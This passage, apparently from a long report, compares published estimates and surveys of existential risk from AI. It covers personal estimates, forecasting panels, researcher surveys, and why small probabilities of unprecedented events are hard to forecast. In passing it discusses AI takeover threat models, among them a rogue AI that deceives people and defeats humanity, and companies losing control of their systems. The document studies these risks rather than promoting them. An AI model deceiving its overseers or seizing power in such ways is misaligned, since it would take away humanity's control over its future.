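Published estimates may also be lower than what specialists believe. A reader argued this in a comment on *draft report on existential risk from power seeking ai*, the forum post that announced Carlsmith's report. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had put the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI within a century at 1% to 10%. Relying on private correspondence in 2017, the reader guessed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would have put the risk of a permanent and drastic loss of the future's value above 10%. The guess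 is weak evidence, and the two estimates cover different risks, but Coxon made a similar claim in 2026, saying that senior staff at AI companies soften their language for the press and express fear in private.

### The typical world and the average world

Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, thinks that multiplying single estimates for each step is misleading. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), he adapted Carlsmith's steps and asked 42 people from the online AI-risk community to estimate the probability of each, assuming that AGI is invented. Their average answers multiplied to 18.7%, and their average direct estimate of the overall risk was 23.2%. But Bates's own best estimate is 1.6%, and he says the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

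He reached this result with a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord developed to explain why we see no aliens. He treated the spread of answers for each step as uncertainty about the step's true probability, instead of using the average answer. He then drew a value for each step, multiplied the values together and repeated this many times to get a distribution of possible risks.

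A two-step example shows why the results are so low. Suppose catastrophe requires both A and B, and each has a true probability of either 10% or 90%. A forecaster who has no idea which considers the four possible combinations equally likely.

| Probability of A | Probability of B | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

Her average for each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. But three of the four worlds have a risk of 9% or less, and the median is 9%, because one unlikely step is enough to make a world fairly safe. With more steps, each world is more likely to contain an unlikely one, so the typical world becomes safer still.

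But the forecaster doesn't know which world she is in, so her own probability of catastrophe is still 25%. Similarly, if Bates draws the steps independently, the average of his distribution must be close to the 18.7% he started with. His method shows that the risk is probably concentrated in a minority of dangerous worlds, but not that the overall risk is 1.6%. In the example, the most dangerous world accounts for 81% of the total risk. Bates notes that a pessimist could put it this way, and adds that even a 1.6% chance of dying would make him think hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger.

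The objection doesn't undermine his practical advice. If most of the danger comes from a few kinds of world, it's worth spending a lot to find out which kind we live in. The survey suggests investigating whether an AI that had gained dangerous power would go on to disempower humanity. The 14 respondents who considered themselves experts gave this a 76% chance, compared with 57% for the whole group, though they agreed with the others on most steps. Bates suspects that people who are already worried are more likely to become experts, so he doesn't treat the higher figure as better informed.

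The result also depends on the steps being unrelated. If A and B in the example are always either both unlikely or both likely, only the 1% and 81% worlds are left. The average risk rises to 41%, and half of all worlds are very dangerous. Real steps may well share causes. If AI systems turn out to be good at deceiving people, for example, they will be harder to align and to stop.

### Every step or any one failure

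Nate Soares thinks such calculations start from the wrong list. His 2022 post *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* instead lists things that must go right for humanity to survive. At least one leading organisation must have a workable strategy and enough time to carry it out. Researchers must solve alignment largely without a real AGI to study. Managers must tell a real solution from a fake one under great pressure, and the technology must not leak. He thinks any one of several failures would be enough to cause ruin, and he puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at over 90%.

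The list a forecaster starts with can determine her central scenario. If she knows nothing about six steps and gives each a probability of 50%, the probability of catastrophe is 1.6% if all six are required and 98.4% if any one is enough. The two-step table can also be read in reverse: if A and B must both go right, its last column gives the chance of survival, and the median risk of catastrophe is 91%.

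Yudkowsky calls it the *multiple-stage fallacy* when someone makes an event look improbable by dividing it into many stages and giving each a modest probability. Soares admits that his own list of hurdles invites the opposite mistake of making survival look too unlikely. The hurdles are related, and a civilisation competent enough to clear one would probably clear others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. Suppose there is a 30% chance that humanity is competent and clears every hurdle, and a 70% chance that it isn't and clears each with a probability of 40%. The average chance of clearing any one hurdle is 58%. With ten hurdles, multiplying the averages gives a 0.4% chance of survival, but the correct figure is 30%, and adding more hurdles can't push it lower. The result in this model depends almost entirely on the chance that humanity is competent,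 and Soares is pessimistic about that mainly because of how governments handled COVID-19.

Carlsmith's multiplication is valid even if the steps are related, because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The estimates themselves are weaker, because it is hard to fully imagine a world where alignment has proved very difficult and AI has already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage, and then judge afresh whether people would regain control. His total also covers only one route to catastrophe, AI takeover. In Christiano's 2023 estimates, 24 of the 46 percentage points of ruin involved no takeover. Like Carlsmith, Soares leaves out misuse, but only because he thinks a world that had cleared all his hurdles could handle it.

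Adding up the risks from several routes is also difficult, because measures against one can make another worse. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting access to advanced AI, which may keep it away from terrorists but also concentrates power. Suppose these two dangers are independent and each has a 20% chance of causing disaster, so the chance of at least one disaster is 36%. If a restriction cuts the first to 10% but raises the second to 30%, the total rises to 37%.

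Carlsmith and Soares differ mostly over what happens once AI systems start to do serious harm. Assuming Carlsmith's first three steps have happened, his remaining figures give a 25% chance of catastrophe. Soares is above 90% even without that assumption. Carlsmith thought there was a 60% chance that people would stop the systems after enormous damage, while Soares thinks humanity has to succeed before then. A commenter called titotal pointed out that Soares's essay assumes, without arguing for it, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that human intelligence falls well short of what is possible, and cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human Go play after about three days of playing against itself.

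MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a similar argument in the form that Soares prefers. An AI could outperform people through speed, mathematical ability or several other advantages, any one of which would be enough. This is a good reason to expect that some AI will eventually be far better than people at science and engineering, but it is weaker evidence about whether the first dangerous systems would win a conflict.

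Another commenter suggested that an early disaster might prompt a huge effort to prevent a worse one. Soares had called this wishful thinking. The events of 2026 count partly against him. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July asking the American government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research. In September Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him. Soares could reply that none of this obliges anyone to stop. Christiano doubts that companies would notice in time that they were losing control. He also worries that if a company did notice and paused, its security might not be good enough to prevent someone from stealing the system and carrying on.

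## What surveys and forecasting panels report

Christiano, Carlsmith and Soares each published a personal estimate, and none of them claims to speak for the field. Several research groups have each asked dozens, hundreds or thousands of people the same questions about AI. Some of these groups also asked what people thought was likely to happen, and found that many who expect a good future from AI also see a serious chance of disaster.

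### What experts think is most likely

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same people about AI since the summer of 2025 for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in rounds called waves. The first report, by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), covers 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from Wave 8 of the institute's survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute asked how much AI would have changed society by 2040, using the forecaster Nate Silver's scale for ranking inventions by their impact. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts on average gave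 a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which leaves 30% for level 7 and below.

Electricity is both the most likely level and the median in the experts' forecasts, and Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity. But the experts put as much probability on the two higher levels combined as on electricity, so reporting only that they expect AI to match electricity would leave out a more than one-in-three chance of something far larger. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the change to take decades, whereas the panel was forecasting only 14 years ahead.

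Expectations have risen since the first wave. Among people who answered both times, the share of experts who thought level 8 most likely grew from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters moved from level 7 to level 8. Even so, three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

The scale measures how much a technology changes society, for better or worse, so a technology that wiped out humanity would presumably rank near the top. The institute asked separately whether AI's effects would be good. 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expect AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. But 68% of experts also expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

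The most recent wave, in June and July 2026, covered the benefits of AI and included no questions about catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, and sees a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Growiec and Prettner assumed 30% growth when they calculated how much extinction risk growth could justify, so the panel's median forecast would justify less risk.

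The panel may be underestimating how fast AI is improving. METR, a research organisation, measures the longest software task that an AI system can complete, based on how many hours a skilled person would need to do it. In Wave 8, the median expert predicted that the record for tasks completed 80% of the time would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so most of the rise that the median expert predicted for the rest of the year came within weeks. This does not show that the panel is wrong about harm.

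### The same panel on disaster

Wave 9 followed within weeks, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median estimates of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The public is less hopeful than the experts about AI's overall effect but also less inclined to expect such an event.

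Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. The median expert gave the event a 62% chance overall, which implies about 16% by 2031. The forecasters most often imagined errors in systems that run critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They imagined transport accidents and deliberate attacks less often. One airliner crash caused by faulty automatic control could be enough to count, so the 62% forecast is for an event the world could survive and learn from.

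The institute also asked about a global catastrophe directly caused by AI, killing more than a tenth of humanity, or over 830 million people, within five years. The median expert put the probability by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly, and the probability by 2100 at 2% and 10%. If every expert thinks faster progress means more danger, each one's overall estimate must lie between their two conditional estimates, and the overall median must lie between the two medians. The median expert would then consider a catastrophe by 2050 at least 12 times less likely than the smaller event.

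Participants disagreed about why the gap should be so wide. Some wrote that they expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Carlsmith and Soares also disagree about whether this would happen. Much of the gap between 62% and 5% therefore depends on whether people would respond to a warning in time, and the forecasts of catastrophe already include each panellist's guess about how people would respond.

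### The 2022 tournament

The institute had used the same definition of catastrophe in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters. Since nobody could check a forecast for 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting other groups' answers and for writing persuasive arguments.

The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and the chance of extinction at 3%, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, a question-and-answer page on AI risk. The median superforecaster put them at 2.13% and about 0.4%. These figures suggest that AI experts thought about a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and superforecasters a little under a fifth, though dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what a typical participant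 believed.

The extinction medians are imprecise because the groups were small. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists them with 95% confidence intervals. The median was 3% for AI experts (0.49% to 10%) and 0.38% for superforecasters (0.10% to 0.75%). It was 2% for specialists in nuclear and biological risk and 4.75% for people who study existential risk in general. The superforecasters' interval lies below those of the last two groups but overlaps slightly with the AI experts'. The intervals of the three specialist groups all overlap, so their medians give little reason to rank one group above another.

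Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their estimates predate most of the events that now dominate the debate. The difference between the AI experts' 12% and the 2% to 10% from Wave 9 doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the institute recruited different experts for the two projects.

### What AI researchers answer

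AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys a much larger population, people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and 2,778 researchers took part in October 2023. That year, Grace and her co-authors asked one group how likely it was that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it in a similarly permanent and severe way. The question had no deadline. Other groups got slightly different wordings, and the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording.

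All respondents also answered a broader question. They assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the researchers who thought bad outcomes were more likely, more than half gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

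AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies (10%), and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general question about extinction and disempowerment was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

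The median had doubled in a year, but opinion had moved much less. People asked for such a probability tend to choose round numbers like 1%, 5% or 10%, so the median jumps from one popular answer to the next. In 2023, 47% of the people who got the general question gave at least 10%, so a shift of a few percentage points was enough to raise the median from 5% to 10%. On the question about five outcomes, the median stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, even though the share who gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

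The range of answers is more informative than either median. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, notes that a quarter of researchers in the 2024 survey gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He asks what a non-expert should do when the field cannot agree on anything. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a study of 241 AI models' answers to the same question, reports that researchers' answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%.

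Researchers' views on how fast AI should develop may have changed more than their estimates of the risk. In 2023, 35% of researchers surveyed said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 39% preferred faster progress. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The surveys asked different questions, and a person might find slower progress reassuring without wanting anyone to impose it. The two groups of researchers may also differ.

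### People who work on existential risk

The highest medians come from people who work on preventing catastrophe. The Summit on Existential Security is an invitation-only meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25%, the mean was 34.1%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

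The question did not mention AI. It covered anything that might end humanity or its control of the future, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and at least one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Most of the others probably had AI in mind, but any list of AI risk estimates that includes the 25% should carry a warning.

Attendees also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One would not count a future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today were gone. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought such a future would not necessarily be bad. Two people who both answered 25% may therefore have been forecasting quite different outcomes.

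Even in this group, the typical member expected humanity to survive and keep control of its future. Only nine of the 59 put the risk at 70% or more. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a minority view among people who work on these dangers professionally, as well as among AI researchers in general. This is evidence about opinion, and it would be stronger if the members had formed their views independently. One commenter on the results pointed out that the organisers had invited people who largely shared an outlook and had given them some of the same essays to read.

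### The MIT Delphi study

In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others reasoned and revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the study had three rounds. The panel included academics, government officials, staff of national AI safety institutes and people who manage AI risk at banks and other large companies.

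MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports expert estimates for 24 AI risks. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, once assuming that governments and companies add no new protections against AI and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective steps. Without new protections, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With the protective steps, the estimates fell, but all 24 risks stayed above 5% and five stayed above 10%: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

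The study's list of catastrophic risks includes inequality and environmental harm because it counts more than human extinction as catastrophic. The University of Queensland (2026) describes the threshold as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, publishes the full scale, and its top level runs from $100 billion in losses to an existential threat to humanity. That level could therefore include both a very bad year for online fraud and human extinction.

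Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions within five years. But experts in the underlying study who gave a fifth of their probability to the top severity level may have been thinking of a million deaths, a financial disaster or a dictatorship. The study does not report how they divided that probability among these outcomes.

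### The estimates side by side

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal panel, experts, 2026 | An AI-driven event causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | median 62% |
| Longitudinal panel, experts, 2026 | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | The same | 2100 | median 12% |
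| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | The same | 2100 | median 2.13% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | AI causes extinction | 2100 | median 3% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | The same | 2100 | median 0.38% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none | median 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | none | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
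| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | median 25%, mean 34.1% |
| MIT Delphi panel, late 2025 | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, for each of 24 risks | 2030 | above 10% for 18 risks |

### Why the numbers are so far apart

Differences in the size of the event explain the largest gaps. A forecaster can consistently put 62% on the first row and 2% on the second, because the second event is more than ten million times deadlier than the smallest one that would satisfy the first. Thresholds that include financial losses are harder to compare. In 2025 Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from online crime to the FBI, and the median expert in Wave 9 expects $25 billion in 2026 even if AI progresses slowly, which would total $125 billion over five years at that rate. Most of that crime doesn't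 need AI, but an expert's estimate of the chance of a "catastrophe" could range from remote to nearly certain depending on whether she counts gradual losses or only a single event.

The Delphi experts probably look so much more alarmed than the longitudinal panel because one disaster can count under several of their 24 risks. If the risks were independent, with 18 at 10% and six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 89%. If they overlapped completely, it would equal the chance of the likeliest risk, which is about one in five on the figure that Axios reports. The median expert in Wave 9 of the longitudinal panel gave about 16% to an event of only 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The two panels' results are close only if the Delphi risks overlap almost entirely. Otherwise the panels disagree, or the Delphi experts were counting slow harms, such as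 the erosion of democracy, that the Wave 9 question excludes.

Counting disempowerment raises estimates. The tournament and Wave 9 forecasts covered only deaths, so they exclude a future in which people live comfortably under AI systems they can never overrule. The researchers and the safety leaders were asked to include such futures. This can make a large difference to one person's estimates. In 2023, Christiano's figure for a ruined future was more than double his figure for most people dying. The safety leaders' 25% may therefore be closer to the tournament's 3% than it looks, but nobody can say how much closer without asking them about extinction alone.

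Small changes in wording affect answers even when the event hardly changes. AI Impacts asked some researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances, and others about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than the outcome in general. Yet 51% of those asked about loss of control gave a probability of at least 10%, against 47% of those asked about AI in general. Chance may account for part of the difference. A plausible explanation for the rest is that people find a specific route to disaster easier to imagine than disaster in general. When AI Impacts added a 100-year limit to the general question, the share fell to 41%.

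Question wording has a much bigger effect on dates. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave an even chance by 2098. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. AI Impacts does not know why they are 56 years apart.

When people have no firm opinion, the format of a question can strongly affect their answers. In a test connected with the 2022 tournament, members of the public gave a median estimate of existential risk of 5% in one version of a question and about one in 15 million in another. The versions offered different example probabilities, and one asked for percentages while the other asked for odds. Experts probably have steadier views, but they can be influenced too. The organisers' background reading on AI listed seven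 earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, so participants who were unsure could easily have started from that figure.

In Wave 1 of its longitudinal panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" over "slow" or "moderate" as the best description of what had happened. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster who was sure that progress would be moderate, and that 23% of her colleagues would call it rapid, would also have answered 23%. The institute corrected its report after readers objected. Because the 23% is not a probability of rapid progress, it can't be used as the weight for the rapid scenario to combine the two Wave 9 forecasts into a single overall risk.

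### Who gets asked

None of these groups is a random sample, and how members are selected tends to correlate with how worried they are about AI. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has treated AI as a leading threat to humanity for years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the difference between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% may therefore reflect the influence of the people around them. People may also join the movement because they have studied the danger and found it serious. The figures alone can't separate these explanations, and the same problem arose in Bates's survey, where the experts were more pessimistic than everyone else.

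The AI Impacts surveys avoid the crudest form of selection bias because they invite people from a list of authors rather than through personal connections. But nine in ten people who received the 2024 invitation did not reply, and researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to reply. In the 2023 survey, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, and her colleagues found that most groups they could compare had replied at similar rates. They could compare only traits they could observe before anyone answered, which did not include opinions about extinction.

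The sample may also be biased in the opposite direction. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws its list from. These researchers see new systems first. If Coxon is right that senior staff express more fear in private than in public, a sample that fully represented these companies might give a higher figure.

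### Averages of people who disagree

The mean is higher than the median wherever both appear in the table, because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. The nine safety leaders who answered 70% or more contribute more than 10 percentage points of the group's 34.1% mean. Without them, the mean would be between 23% and 28%, close to the whole group's median.

Neither average is the true opinion of the group. The mean is what an outsider should believe if she thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right and has no other evidence. She may have good reason to trust some respondents more than others, such as superforecasters over researchers, but her figure then depends on whom she trusts.

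The Delphi figures are means, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute mostly publishes medians for catastrophe, which affects comparisons between them. If nine out of ten experts put a risk at 1% and the tenth puts it at 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%. That risk would be right at the Delphi study's 10% threshold but look negligible in the institute's reports.

Averages also hide the difference between two kinds of uncertainty. Murphy and her colleagues found that, across all the questions in the panel's early waves, about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A panel can produce a median of 5% because everyone is unsure and answers about 5%, or because half of its members answer close to zero and half answer much higher. The 2024 survey of AI researchers looks more like the second case, with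 a quarter at 1% or below and a quarter at 25% or above, so a government that wants to act on "the expert view" has to choose among several.

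## Whether small probabilities of unprecedented events can be forecast

Forecasters usually earn trust when their forecasts can be checked against outcomes. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a thousand different days, anyone can count how many of those days were wet. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, so a government has no such record to help it choose among experts who disagree. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction by AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, an eightfold difference.

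### What one outcome can reveal

The two median forecasts of extinction by 2100 are about 0.4% and 3%, which imply survival probabilities of 99.6% and 97%. Survival is therefore only 1.027 times as likely if the lower figure is right. An observer who began by thinking that either figure was equally likely to be right, and who finds humanity alive in 2101, would give the lower one a probability of 50.7%, a change of less than one percentage point after decades of waiting. Extinction would favour the higher figure by 7.5 to 1, but nobody would be alive to use that evidence.

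She could learn more from many similar cases. Each survival multiplies the odds in favour of the lower figure by the same 1.027, so to reach odds of 20 to 1 she needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{\ln(0.996/0.97)} \approx 113$$

cases. She would have to watch 113 independent worlds face the same danger, and all of them would have to survive.

Forecasters could collect enough cases of ordinary rare events, such as bank failures or coups, to test their small probabilities. In a thousand questions, events with a true probability of 0.4% should happen about four times and events with a probability of 3% about 30 times, so it would be easy to identify a forecaster who confused the two. A good record would be the best available evidence for trusting someone's small probabilities. But researchers have barely studied forecasts this low, and even a good record would not resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt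 about forecasting unprecedented events.

### Why scores reward people who ignore the tail

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that scoring fails to catch people who exaggerate small risks, but it is just as bad at catching people who neglect them. Suppose a tournament includes ten independent questions about disasters, each with a true probability of 3%. A careful forecaster answers 3% on each, a complacent one answers 0.01%, and they agree on all the other questions. Under any standard scoring rule, the lower forecast scores better when the disaster doesn't happen. The chance that none of the ten happens is $0.97^{10}$, or about 74%, so the complacent forecaster usually finishes ahead.

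Even on average, the Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster who neglects a small risk of disaster. If the true probability is $p$ and he reports $q$, his expected extra penalty is $(q-p)^2$, which is about 0.0009 when his forecast is 0.03 too low. If he also said 71% where a careful forecaster said 70%, about an unrelated event that then happened, his penalty for that event would be 0.0059 smaller than the careful forecaster's. That would offset the expected extra penalty from six neglected disasters.

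The logarithmic score is much harsher, but its penalty applies only if the disaster happens, and nobody would be left to calculate the score after extinction.

### The first results of the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

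Individual participants were still less accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The "no change" rule always gives extinction a probability of zero, so it will outscore anyone who gives a higher probability unless extinction happens.

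Taking the median of the participants' answers raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, because individual errors partly cancelled. Even so, the median was no more accurate than the rule that extends the trend.

The clearest errors concerned AI, where almost everyone expected slower progress.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
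| Best AI score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each group were a single forecaster and the four results were independent, this evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results depend on how fast language models improved in general, so together they may be little stronger than one result, which would favour the experts by about 3 to 1.

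The experts' expectation of rapid change made their forecasts less accurate on other questions. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts did so by more.

The institute also divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, so the two sides' forecasting records so far give no reason to prefer 0.4% or 3%. Skill at short-term questions may have nothing to do with judging extinction, or 38 mostly uneventful questions may be too few to identify the skilled forecasters.

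The results bear on one reason for the superforecasters' low figures, which is their view of how soon very capable AI will arrive. In 2022 their median forecast for extinction by AI before 2050 was 0.03%, and they saw only about a 20% chance that Nick Bostrom would have declared by then that AGI existed. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that if they had been certain AGI would arrive by 2050, their extinction estimate would have been about 0.15%, still far below the AI experts' 1.1%. This calculation is rough, because it divides medians and because faster progress might also make AGI more dangerous by leaving less time to prepare. But it suggests that most of the gap comes from the superforecasters' view of what AGI would do rather than when it would arrive.

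### Forecasts for 2025 from a worried group

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's forecasts about 2025 from a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. The respondents were unusually alarmed about AI. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction.

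The forecasters' median prediction for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, close to the actual 40.7% at the end of the year. They underestimated the best score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, predicting 62% when the best system reached 82%.

Their forecasts of AI's effects on the world were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. One such miss is weak evidence about their judgement, since events given a 30% chance often happen, but Epoch found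 a plausible reason for it, which is that many of them had doubted that a model could give useful help to someone with only basic training.

Forecasters who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. As in the 2022 tournament, neither side of the long-run dispute was more accurate over a few years.

### How the question changes the answer

Describing probabilities in words, as some people think experts should do for unprecedented risks, loses information on ordinary political questions. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) found that rounding 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into coarser categories made them less informative. But this result does not establish that people can distinguish 0.4% from 3% for an event that has never happened.

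The tournament's raw answers suggest that many small probabilities of unprecedented events cannot be forecast. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest estimate above zero, and some participants answered exactly zero. Most AI experts' answers for 2100 lay between one in a thousand and near certainty. Their answers for 2030 varied by a factor of about 10 billion.

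Taken literally, an answer of zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, although she may only have meant "too small to bother with". A single zero can also distort a summary of several forecasts. If five people answer 0%, 0.0001%, 0.1%, 1% and 20%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 4.2%. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five answers, is a common choice when answers span many powers of ten, but here it is zero because one person answered zero, perhaps after rounding down.

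The institute's test on the public, which compared percentages with odds, shows how such answers arise. Participants who answered in odds completed the phrase "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a newborn will become US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 2% when given as a percentage and 1 in 30 million when given as odds, a difference of a factor of 600,000. Someone who thinks extinction is "possible but extremely unlikely" may write 1% when asked for a percentage, because smaller percentages look strange, but one in a million after reading about lightning.

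The test changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. Researchers could find out by testing each format with each set of examples. Running that experiment on AI experts would be more useful still, because governments rely on their medians. If the experts' 3% fell even tenfold when they answered in odds, it would be lower than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Checking whether its probabilities are coherent is one of the few ways to test a long-range forecast today. Extinction by 2030 cannot be more likely than extinction by 2050, yet one participant recalled that some people in the tournament had given answers of that kind. Organisers can discard incoherent answers without waiting for 2100, but a coherent answer can still be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

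The tournament also rewarded people for predicting one another's answers, a method that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed in *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022). A forecaster who can predict what both superforecasters and experts will say probably understands both groups' arguments. But if everyone shares a mistake, she can predict their answers perfectly and make the same mistake herself.

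Questions about other people's opinions are also easy to misread, as happened with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 23% figure for rapid progress. The share of people expected to choose an outcome can differ from the probability of that outcome. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win the election.

### Asking language models instead

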